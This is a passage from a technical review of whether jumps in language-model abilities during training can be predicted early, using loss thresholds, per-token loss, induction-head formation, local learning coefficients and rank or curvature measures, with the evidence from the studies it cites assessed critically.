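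A developer could use a loss threshold to forecast when an ability will appear. Suppose earlier models all began to solve a certain kind of problem at a loss of 2.2. If the current run is at 2.3 and its loss is falling by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, the ability should appear in about 10,000 steps. The developer would then have advance warning of a specific ability, and could check the forecast against further runs to find out how often it was wrong.

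But the developer can know the threshold only if an earlier model has already crossed it. A company whose new model has a lower loss than any before it has no such record for the abilities that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made this point in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss scale. OpenAI learned that groundbreaking mathematics begins at about 0.76 only by reaching that loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 extrapolates from earlier drops that brought new abilities, but it doesn't name any abilities to expect. It would also be hard to prove wrong, since almost any impressive result could count as transformative.

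### How an average hides a jump

A new ability that affects few tokens barely changes the average loss. If it cuts the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand, the average falls by only 0.002 nats. That equals the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 in Kaplan's figures, which is too small to be taken as a sign of a new ability.

Some of the difficulty is noise. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over a batch of 2 million tokens will vary by about 0.0014 nats by chance. In practice it varies more, because tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard together. The developer can remove most of this noise by scoring the same held-out text each time, and a sudden drop of 0.002 nats might then be visible.

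A developer who saw a drop in the loss curve would still not know what had caused it. A drop of 2 nats on one token in a thousand changes the average loss as much as a drop of 0.02 nats on one token in ten, which might come only from slightly better prediction of punctuation. Losses on other tokens can also rise at the same time and cancel the drop entirely.

The quantization model, a theory Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, describes learning entirely as a series of discrete steps. At each step a model gains a separate skill, which it either has or lacks, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The loss can still fall along a smooth curve if the usefulness of the skills follows a power law.

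For a simple version, let skill number k matter for a share of the tokens proportional to 1/k², with shares that add up to one, and let each skill save 2 nats wherever it applies. The error still to be removed is then the sum over all the skills that the model has yet to learn:

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining | Drop caused by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
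| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0000012 |

The remaining loss falls about tenfold whenever the number of skills grows tenfold, which looks like steady progress on a graph even though the model learned each skill all at once. As the last column shows, skills that are useful on few tokens come late and barely affect the average. The abilities a developer worries about, such as designing a pathogen, are probably relevant to very little of the text that the model reads, so the loss curve would give little warning of them. Real skills surely differ in how much they save per token, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the tendency doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

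The theory would also predict the order in which a model learns skills if someone could list the skills in advance and say how often each is useful, but nobody has such a list for a frontier model.

### Splitting the loss

A developer can avoid the dilution by averaging the loss over only the tokens where the ability matters. In the example above, those are one token in a thousand, and their average loss falls by the full 2 nats.

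In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the error on individual tokens. They trained a model with 124 million weights five times, for a million steps each time, with a different seed and data order in each run. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, at intervals that grew from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end, and measured each checkpoint's error on the same million tokens of unseen text.

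The average loss fell smoothly, while the error on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. These sudden changes and the broad stages of learning were surprisingly consistent between runs. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions at first resembled simple word frequencies, then the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences, in that order.

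Some of what a model learns early is predictable before a run starts, because developers can count the tokens in the training data. Models learn frequent tokens earlier, with less variation between runs, and are less likely to forget them later. But these patterns concern ordinary word prediction, and Chang and colleagues found them after their runs had finished. The timing of a particular skill may be much less regular, as it was for number repetition in the Pythia models.

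Like Howe's first rule, Chang and colleagues' rule for dating when a model learns a token works only in hindsight, so a live monitor could not apply it. They fit a smooth curve to the model's error on the token and find where the curve first gets halfway from random guessing to its lowest point, which is unknown until the run ends. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives an error of 15.6 bits. If the lowest point is 3.6 bits, the token counts as learned when the curve reaches 9.6 bits.

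Xia and colleagues also analysed saved checkpoints after training, but one of their results could help a developer make predictions during a run. When models of different sizes reached the same perplexity, largely the same tokens were improving most. The error on the rest stayed flat, or rose before it fell. If this holds more widely, a developer could use a small model to predict which tokens a large one will improve on. They would record which tokens improved at each level of loss in the small run, and expect the same tokens to improve when the large run reaches that level.

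A small model's training is a guide to a larger model's only until the small model stops improving. After that, the larger model may change in ways the small one never did. Xia and colleagues found that early in training, models of all sizes learned to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences with made-up content. The small models stayed at that point, but the larger ones eventually began to assign such sentences lower probability. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have got the direction of the change wrong.

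To track a group of tokens, a developer must first decide which tokens belong together. Kangaslahti and colleagues devised a way to find such groups without choosing them by hand. They split each change in an example's loss into parts that correspond to different directions of movement in the model's weights, then group examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training. Splitting the changes can separate two skills that both help on the same example. On arithmetic problems and ordinary text, the groups matched skills a person could recognise. The method needs a record of how the losses changed, so it finds breakthroughs only after they have happened.

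Its groups could still serve as a watch list for a later run. A developer might take them from a small model, add texts on subjects of particular concern, such as working exploits for known software flaws, and record the loss on each group at every checkpoint of the large run. This would take little more compute than measuring the ordinary loss on held-out text. For some abilities it might even provide early warning, because the error on the relevant tokens can fall substantially before the model's written answers improve. Where the error drops all at once, however, the loss on the watch list falls only when the ability appears. This happened in Howe's experiments, where the alarm based on the loss went off at about the same time as the jump.

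## Which internal circuits form before an ability appears?

The components behind an ability may form before they affect a model's predictions, and therefore before they affect the loss. Researchers can look for these components in saved checkpoints. The best understood is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

### How an induction head works

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, at every earlier position. It then copies information mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

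Suppose a model reads the made-up names "Zorn Pell Quim Zorn" and has to predict the next one. It has never met these names, so word statistics from its training data are no help. Two heads in different layers can solve the problem together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each token's identity into the position after it. The position of "Pell" now also holds the information that "Zorn" came just before.
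2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zorn" computes a query that matches any position preceded by "Zorn". The match is the position of "Pell".
3. The induction head copies "Pell" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens. In an ordinary transformer they need at least two layers, because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer.

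### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much of in-context learning comes from this mechanism. By in-context learning they mean a model's use of earlier text to predict later text better. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights, and measured in-context learning with a simple score:

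score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is a model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so it is negative when the extra context helps. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the model typically assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th.

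The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training for a large model. In the small models, which had a checkpoint every 50 steps, it came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump where it fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

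Unlike most abilities, this one shows up in the average loss, because so much ordinary text repeats itself. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing the recurring name "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

### Cause or coincidence

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but something else could cause both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn to combine layers in general at this point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Their larger models also had only about 15 checkpoints each, so two changes could easily fall between the same two checkpoints by chance.

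They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could blend every position's key with the key before it:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j−1

The model learns the value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. This blending replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer can support induction. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The experiment was meant to test whether the circuit's formation caused the ability, which timing alone cannot show, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes.

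Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from their small models after training. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning turned out to come from the induction heads. Most language models also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately, and there the result is harder to interpret because the two kinds of layer interact. The researchers did not remove heads from their full-size models. They rate their own evidence as follows:

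| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Even the causal results don't give a developer advance warning, because a component can be essential to an ability and still form only when the ability appears. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found this in small transformers that had to label items using examples in their context, where the loss dropped suddenly when the induction circuit formed.

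Some measurements show a short delay between a circuit forming and the ability appearing. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found that accuracy at copying repeated text rose slightly later than the induction heads' scores. But the correct token's average rank, which gives partial credit, improved at about the same time as those scores, so at least part of the delay comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

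The previous-token head is a better candidate for a warning sign, because induction cannot work in an ordinary transformer until some component performs that head's function. Howe found that it forms first in several public model families and built an alarm based on it.

### Predicting the date from the settings

A developer can estimate when induction heads will form before the run even starts. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with different settings, added measurements from public models, and fitted this relation:

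U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here U is the number of training steps before induction heads start to form, B is the number of text sequences in each step, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, U is about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. If the number of sequences per step doubles, the heads start to form after 23 per cent fewer steps but 55 per cent more tokens.

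The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. But individual predictions can be far from the observed values even when the correlation is this high over such a wide range. The Pythia models were trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, so the relation predicts that induction starts at about step 390. Howe measured almost no induction in these models at step 512, but they had it by about step 1,000. The induction heads therefore formed at least 30 per cent later than predicted.

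The relation also gives one date per configuration, so it can't distinguish runs that differ only in their seed. That matters little for induction heads, whose timing hardly varied between seeds, but it matters more for abilities like number repetition in the smaller Pythia models.

The training data determine whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from real word-pair statistics and varied two properties. Frequency (F) is how often a token that appeared earlier in a text comes up again. Reliability (R) is how often the token that followed it the first time then follows it again. After training 60 models, they placed the boundary for induction heads at about

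R = 0.156 × F^−0.378

If repeats make up 10 per cent of the tokens, the same continuation must follow about 37 per cent of the time, rising to about 89 per cent if repeats make up only 1 per cent. A developer could measure both rates in a dataset before training on it.

How context length affects when induction heads form depends on the task. In the relation above, doubling the length of each sequence cuts the number of steps by 35 per cent. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal task in a simplified transformer and found that the time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples it. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another paper. Longer sequences of ordinary text contain more repeats and give the model more tokens per step, which speeds up learning. They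 also contain more wrong positions to attend to, which slows learning, and this effect can dominate in an artificial task. The relation may therefore not hold for a developer whose data differ much from ordinary text.

### Grammar in BERT

BERT is an older language model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that one of BERT's internal structures forms before the ability that depends on it.

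The structure consists of attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. For each grammatical relation, Chen and colleagues picked the head that tracked it best and checked how often its strongest link went to the right word. They measured the ability with pairs of sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model should rate the grammatical sentence as more likely, and random guessing would get half the pairs right.

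The loss dropped steeply over a period spanning 20,000 to 30,000 steps. When the drop began, attention to grammatically related words rose sharply and soon levelled off. As the loss kept falling, grammar scores then began to rise sharply too. This order held for all three seeds, and both rises also appeared with continuous scores.

A developer can compute the attention score at any checkpoint without knowing anything about the finished model, which isn't true of the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking. But Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding the sharpest bend in the whole curve, which is possible only after the run. They also didn't do any runs designed to develop the attention structure without the grammatical ability, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate.

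To find out whether the grammar depends on the structure, they added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. In other runs they rewarded this attention, or applied the penalty only briefly. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Attention to grammatically related words | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
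| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was on throughout training, neither sudden rise clearly occurred. When the structure was made to form at a different time, grammatical ability still followed it. This is stronger evidence than removing attention heads from a finished model, because it shows that the structure matters while the model is learning. Still, the model trained with the penalty throughout scored 0.67, well above chance, so it must have learned some grammar in another way.

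A developer could take the rise in attention as a sign that grammar is about to improve, but the strength of the structure is a poor predictor of how good the grammar will be. Across 25 public BERT models with different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the structure's strength and the grammar score. Rewarding the structure throughout training did not improve the grammar score and made the loss much worse.

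At around step 6,000, the models trained with the short penalty had an early drop in loss of their own, apparently because they were learning to use more distant words. Lifting the penalty well before then made the grammatical structure form sooner and more strongly than usual, although the benefit to the model faded with longer training. Lifting it much later prevented the sharp rise in that structure. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. Adjusting the training procedure during a jump may therefore do lasting damage.

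### Circuits that keep changing

Work from 2026 followed circuits through longer stretches of training and found that many keep changing after the ability is in place. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, every model got fewer than 2 per cent of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, median accuracy across ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model was 96.9 per cent, and it stayed high from then on.

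The circuit kept changing. In a model with 1 billion weights, two attention heads at first carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and a different head later took over. The smallest number of neurons that accounted for at least half of the effect generally shrank during training, but not steadily. In the larger model, it fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 by step 50,000.

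These changes create two problems for monitoring. If a developer watches the next run for a head that was important in a finished model, the model may first gain the ability through other heads. If the developer instead treats any reorganisation as a warning, the warnings will continue long after the model has learned the ability.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found similar turnover among induction heads in three models that each use about a billion weights at a time. The circuits formed within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. About two-thirds of the final induction heads were detectable by then, but so were many heads that later stopped acting as induction heads. For example, if the early circuit had 20 heads and the final one had 12, with 8 in common, two-thirds of the final heads would have been present early. The shared heads would still be only a third of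 the 24 heads in either circuit, which is about the overlap Xu measured.

Xu also tested a possible early sign, the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies. For every head in the sample that ended training as an induction head, this number was raised at or before the checkpoint where the head began to work. That is encouraging, but a sign that appears only at that checkpoint gives no advance warning, and there were only ten checkpoints per model. Xu also chose the heads knowing what they would become, so the result doesn't show how often the sign appears in heads that never become induction heads.

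Monitoring the roles that attention heads fill may be better than monitoring particular heads. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked heads changed while a circuit was forming, but the set of roles (binding, matching and transport) stayed the same.

Some heads also change from a simpler role to a more complex one. Function-vector heads help a model carry out a task that its prompt demonstrates with a few examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many of them start out as induction heads, and that the reverse does not happen. Induction is therefore a plausible precursor of a more advanced ability. But the heads that later changed had induction scores similar to those of the heads that didn't, so the score alone wouldn't show which heads were about to change.

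There is less evidence on harder tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked several tasks through the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. In the final stage, accuracy jumped from 2 to 37 per cent on addition and from 27 to 60 per cent on a set of easy science questions, probably because the training data in this stage emphasise material similar to the tests. The developer chose when to change the data, so the training schedule would have been a useful warning.

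The circuits were hard to isolate. On a simple multiple-choice test about colours, removing the 30 per cent of components that seemed most important cut accuracy from at least 93 per cent to about 29 per cent. Removing a random set of the same size cut it to between 38 and 63 per cent. At 10 per cent, removing a random set lowered accuracy as much as removing the supposed circuit.

### When the last piece arrives

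A component is an early sign of an ability only if the model still has to learn something else the ability requires. The previous-token head is an early sign because the induction head forms after it. If the component is the last one needed, it forms at the same time as the ability.

Baherwani and colleagues describe a case where one missing component held back an ability. They trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the models started to improve after about 100 steps, so almost all of the difficulty was in finding where to attend. In a related task with a single-layer model, two heads suddenly focused on the right positions just as the loss fell, so watching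 them would have given no advance warning.

A general component can also form long before a model uses it for a particular task. The Pythia models had induction heads by about step 1,000, but some of them learned the number-repetition task only much later. An alarm based on induction heads would have gone off very early and been little help in predicting when this ability would arrive.

All of these methods also require knowing which component to measure. Researchers could test for induction heads in new models because they had already worked out the mechanism in a small one, and Chen and colleagues relied on text that linguists had labelled by hand. Nobody has a comparable description of how a model plans a cyberattack or designs a pathogen, so a developer who saved every checkpoint of a run could still not know which heads to examine for early signs of either ability.

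## Does the shape of the loss landscape change before behaviour does?

A developer who doesn't know which components to examine could measure the loss landscape, as some researchers do. The landscape is the loss for every possible setting of the model's weights. Around any checkpoint, some small changes to the weights make the loss much worse and others make no difference. The balance between the two should shift when a new circuit forms, and a developer might detect that shift without knowing what the circuit does.

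### Measuring the room around a checkpoint

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss above the minimum falls. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is w² above the minimum. At a permitted loss of 0.01, w can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of 0.2. At 0.0001, the range is 0.02. The range shrinks tenfold when the permitted loss shrinks a hundredfold, so it is proportional to the permitted loss raised to the power 1/2, and the LLC is that exponent.

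| Loss above the minimum | Range of w at 0.01 | Range of w at 0.0001 | Range shrinks by | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 times | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 times | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 3.2 times | 1/4 |
| 0 (w has no effect) | unlimited | unlimited | nothing | 0 |

The first two rows have the same LLC although one valley is much steeper. Researchers more often describe a landscape by its curvature, which they calculate from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Curvature differs between the first two rows (2 and 200) but is zero in the other two, so it can't distinguish a weight that matters a little from one that doesn't matter at all.

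For a model with many weights, the volume at a permitted loss ε is approximately

V(ε) = c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a second, less important property of the landscape. If the loss rises quadratically in every one of d independent directions, λ is d/2. Every weight that has no effect lowers it by 1/2. The LLC is therefore a kind of count of the weights that the model's current solution really uses.

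The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, and the theory gives a reason to expect sudden changes. It concerns Bayesian inference, which keeps every possible setting of the weights in play and shifts its preference as data arrive. After n examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

A simple solution can be favoured at first, but a more complex one that fits better can overtake it as the number of examples grows. If the complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower and its local learning coefficient (LLC) is 10 higher, it becomes favoured at about 117,000 examples.

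In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues used this trade-off to explain why an ability can appear during training and then disappear. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input, drawing the rules from a fixed set. With a medium-sized set, the models first learned a general method that works for any rule, then replaced it with a more complex one specialised to the rules in the set.

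A developer can't use the formula to predict when the transition will happen, though. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and the formula needs the loss and LLC of the later solution, while a developer can measure only the current one during a run.

### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for millions of weights, so researchers sample weights near the checkpoint and see how much worse they perform:

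1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a random batch, pull them back towards the checkpoint, and add random noise.
3. Record the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times, then average the recorded losses.

The estimate is

LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

n is the number of examples, and β is a setting that controls how strongly sampling is weighted toward low loss. If the loss is quadratic in some direction, random noise in that direction raises the average loss by about 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the 1/2 in the table, while a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

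The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a model partway through training isn't at one. The sampler may therefore move to weights with lower loss and make the estimate far too low. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint prevents this, but researchers have to find the right strength by trial and error, and settings that work at the end of training can fail on earlier checkpoints. A developer in a live run would have to choose the settings without having seen the later checkpoints. *From Global to Local* (2025) calculates exact values to test samplers on artificial cases where a formula exists, but there is no such formula for a large transformer.

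### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC through the training of two models. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer linear rules from examples. The researchers used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide each model's training into five stages, then looked for changes in its behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

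| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | Began to use word position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language | after 17,000 | Nothing identified |
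| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000 to 126,000 and 126,000 to 320,000 | Became less reliable on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | after 320,000 | Nothing identified |

The first four language stages appeared in all five seeds, as did all five regression stages.

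Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC can reveal developments that the loss does not show. Only two of the four boundaries in the regression model are clearly visible in its loss. Hessian statistics, which measure curvature, missed three of the four, so they could not replace the LLC. Using the LLC required no prior knowledge of the mechanism, unlike the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking, but researchers still have to find out what a detected change means.

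The researchers drew the boundaries after training. They smoothed the whole LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and looked for points where the slope was near zero. Where the boundaries fall depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero counts as flat. Even if a developer fixes those choices in advance, they can't recognise a low point until the curve has started to rise again.

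They report only that the LLC's stages "coincide" with changes in structure and behaviour, not that the LLC changes first, and they leave open whether one causes the other. The direction of the LLC's change is also ambiguous. The language model's LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, just before in-context learning improved, but the regression model's LLC fell while that model was becoming less reliable.

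One of their other measurements did change early. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later made up the induction circuit began to pass information to each other, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had the finished model.

Hoogland and colleagues expect only broad developments, such as in-context learning, to affect the landscape enough to produce separate plateaus. A skill that matters for little of the text could easily go undetected in the landscape, as it could in the average loss.

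The estimates for the language model took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, although a version that required less computation took about 2 hours per run on Google's AI chips. The computing time seems to grow in proportion to the number of weights. Estimates for a model with 3 billion weights would then take a thousand times as long.

### Five measures compared

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, examined which measures change before behaviour. The February 2026 version covers five transformers with 405,000 to 85 million weights. Each trained on eight tasks at once, from copying symbols to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. That makes 120 cases in which an ability could emerge, though Billa counts only about 40 as independent because a task that is hard for a model at one level is usually hard for it at the others.

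The most successful measure, RankMe, describes the model's internal activity. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the model and measured how many directions the final layer's activations spread across:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th direction's share of the total spread. If four directions have equal shares, RankMe is 4. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is about 1.2. This effective rank fell sharply for every task in the first few hundred steps and later recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 at every model size, which is consistent with the circle that Nanda and colleagues found, since a circle needs two dimensions.

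Billa later revised the paper, adding a sixth model with 151 million weights. Several results changed:

| Measure | How often it led, February version | How often it led, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of representations (RankMe) | 75 to 100% of hard tasks, depending on model size | 100% of hard tasks |
| Effective rank of gradients | about 62% | 38% |
| Rank of gradient covariance | about 50% | 100%, but too noisy to rely on |
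| Curvature (largest Hessian eigenvalue) | 17% | 100%, but too noisy to rely on |
| LLC | 0 of 24 cases | no distinct change beforehand |

The rows below RankMe mostly describe the smallest model, the only one for which Billa estimated the LLC. In 23 of the 24 LLC cases, the estimate and the behaviour changed at the same checkpoint, and in the other the behaviour changed first. The curvature figure rose because Billa first measured the curvature of the model's overall loss, which mixes all the tasks together, and later measured it for each task separately. The February version lists computing time for Hessian work only on the Pythia models, so its 17 per cent may not come from the same experiment as the other figures.

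RankMe's lead is less impressive than it looks. In the revised version, RankMe counts as leading if it reaches its lowest point before the model answers at least half of the questions correctly at three checkpoints in a row. It reaches that point within about 1,000 steps on every task, and the hard tasks are the ones that take thousands of steps to learn, so a score of 100 per cent is almost guaranteed. RankMe also collapsed for multiplication in the smallest model, but that model never reached 50 per cent on the hardest multiplication problems, so the collapse would have been a false alarm for that ability.

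The February version used a stricter comparison. Billa measured how much RankMe and behaviour each changed from one checkpoint to the next, then shifted one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints to find where they matched best. In the smallest model, RankMe led behaviour in 86 per cent of cases, with a median lead of about 700 steps. But the calculation needs the complete record, including the jump itself, so a developer couldn't have run it before the jump.

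Billa also tested whether RankMe's lowest value predicts which of two tasks a model learns first. Guessing would be right for half of the pairs. RankMe was right for 88 per cent of pairs with one easy task and one hard one, but anyone could have predicted that order from the tasks themselves. It was right for 78 per cent of pairs of hard tasks and 27 per cent of pairs of easy ones. When two tasks swapped order between one model size and another, RankMe predicted the swap only 26 per cent of the time.

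The versions also differ in when abilities appeared. In the February version, the smallest model learned to sort five numbers at step 9,000. In the revision it did so at step 1,100, and Billa moved sorting from the hard tasks to the easy ones. The 78 per cent figure depended heavily on sorting being the easiest of the hard tasks, so it may no longer hold.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), by contrast, reports that skills emerge in a similar order across model families, and that a model's internal representations can be used to predict how its performance on combined tasks will develop. These representations contain far more information than a single number for their spread. Effective rank is an imperfect guide even for finished models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured it in the output weights of 108 small models and found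 it "predictive but not deterministic" of performance.

A simpler measure in Billa's data, the log-probability of the correct answer, gave earlier warning. It passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50 per cent. If accuracy passed 50 per cent at step 6,000, the log-probability would have passed its midpoint between steps 400 and 2,000. Billa set this measure aside because the models still got at most about 15 per cent of answers right at that point, but an early warning has to come before the model can do the task. A live monitor would need a fixed threshold, because the midpoint can't be known until the rise is over.

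### From toy tasks to Pythia

RankMe also collapsed and recovered in the Pythia models, but in the February version it did not reliably change before particular abilities did. It changed after behaviour did in the model with 160 million weights, and the results were mixed in the one with 410 million. Billa suggests that the toy experiment worked because the test examples came from the same source as the training data. Pythia was trained on general text but tested on small sets of questions that Billa supplied.

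The revised version reports one success, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. On a logical deduction test that was hard for the model, RankMe changed about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared. On the easy tests there was no gap. This is a single result, and the test has only 26 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by almost 4 percentage points. The result justifies testing more hard tasks on more models, but it is too little evidence to base a warning system on.

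### Did the LLC results really conflict?

In February, Billa presented the LLC result as a contrast with that of Hoogland and colleagues. The revised version says the results agree, which is the better reading because both studies found that the LLC and behaviour change together. Billa's checkpoints were at least 100 steps apart, too far to show whether the LLC changed very slightly before behaviour.

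The experiments also differed in what the models were learning, which could matter. Hoogland's language model was learning to predict ordinary text, where in-context learning affects a large share of tokens. Billa's models were learning eight separate tasks, and progress on any of them could change the loss landscape.

The sampling also differed. Billa took 500 sampling steps at each checkpoint and discarded the first 100. Hoogland and colleagues used only 200 steps for their language model, though they repeated them in 20 separate chains. The greater difference is in the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, which was 10,000 in Billa's experiment and about 100 in theirs. If only the pull and the noise acted on a weight, it would typically stray from its checkpoint value by one over the square root of that strength, which is 0.01 in Billa's experiment and about 0.1 in theirs.

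*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the usual settings let the sampler move the weights of a billion-weight Pythia model by several times their normal size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate mostly reflected the pull. For samples that stay very close to the checkpoint, the formula reduces to a multiple of the average curvature, which the LLC is supposed to improve on. Billa's estimates barely changed when repeated, but a very strong pull would make them stable whether or not they were right. The result of 0 in 24 is therefore good evidence against using this way of estimating the LLC as an alarm, but weaker evidence against the LLC itself.

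### Curvature before grokking

Grokking is a simpler case, because the network has only one thing left to learn. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes it as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a general one with a lower LLC. Both have almost no loss on the training examples, so the theory favours the general solution, which is simpler. But the LLC indicates only which solution the network should end up with, because the timing of the move depends on the training procedure.

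Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found a measure of curvature that does rise early. The researcher trains two copies of the model from the same weights, one on batch A and then B, the other on B and then A. The measure is the distance between the two copies' final weights, divided by the product of the sizes of the two updates. If the landscape has no curvature, the order makes no difference and the distance is zero.

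Xu's alarm goes off when the measure exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. A developer could apply this rule during a run, because it uses only past readings. Xu tested it on small transformers that translated simple commands into actions or tracked the depth of nested brackets. Of 13 runs on the command task, 12 grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of them and in all 15 bracket runs that grokked. Disturbing the weights in ways that increased the measure made grokking happen about 32 per cent sooner on commands and 50 per cent sooner on brackets, so the curvature seems to be part of the process that leads to grokking.

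This is the strongest evidence that the landscape can change first, but the alarm says little about when the jump will come. In the slowest runs, the lead was 90 to 97 per cent of the time to grokking, so the alarm went off near the start and the network then took a very long time to change. Xu fitted a formula for the lead on the command task:

lead = 0.149 × (step at which the network groks)^1.18

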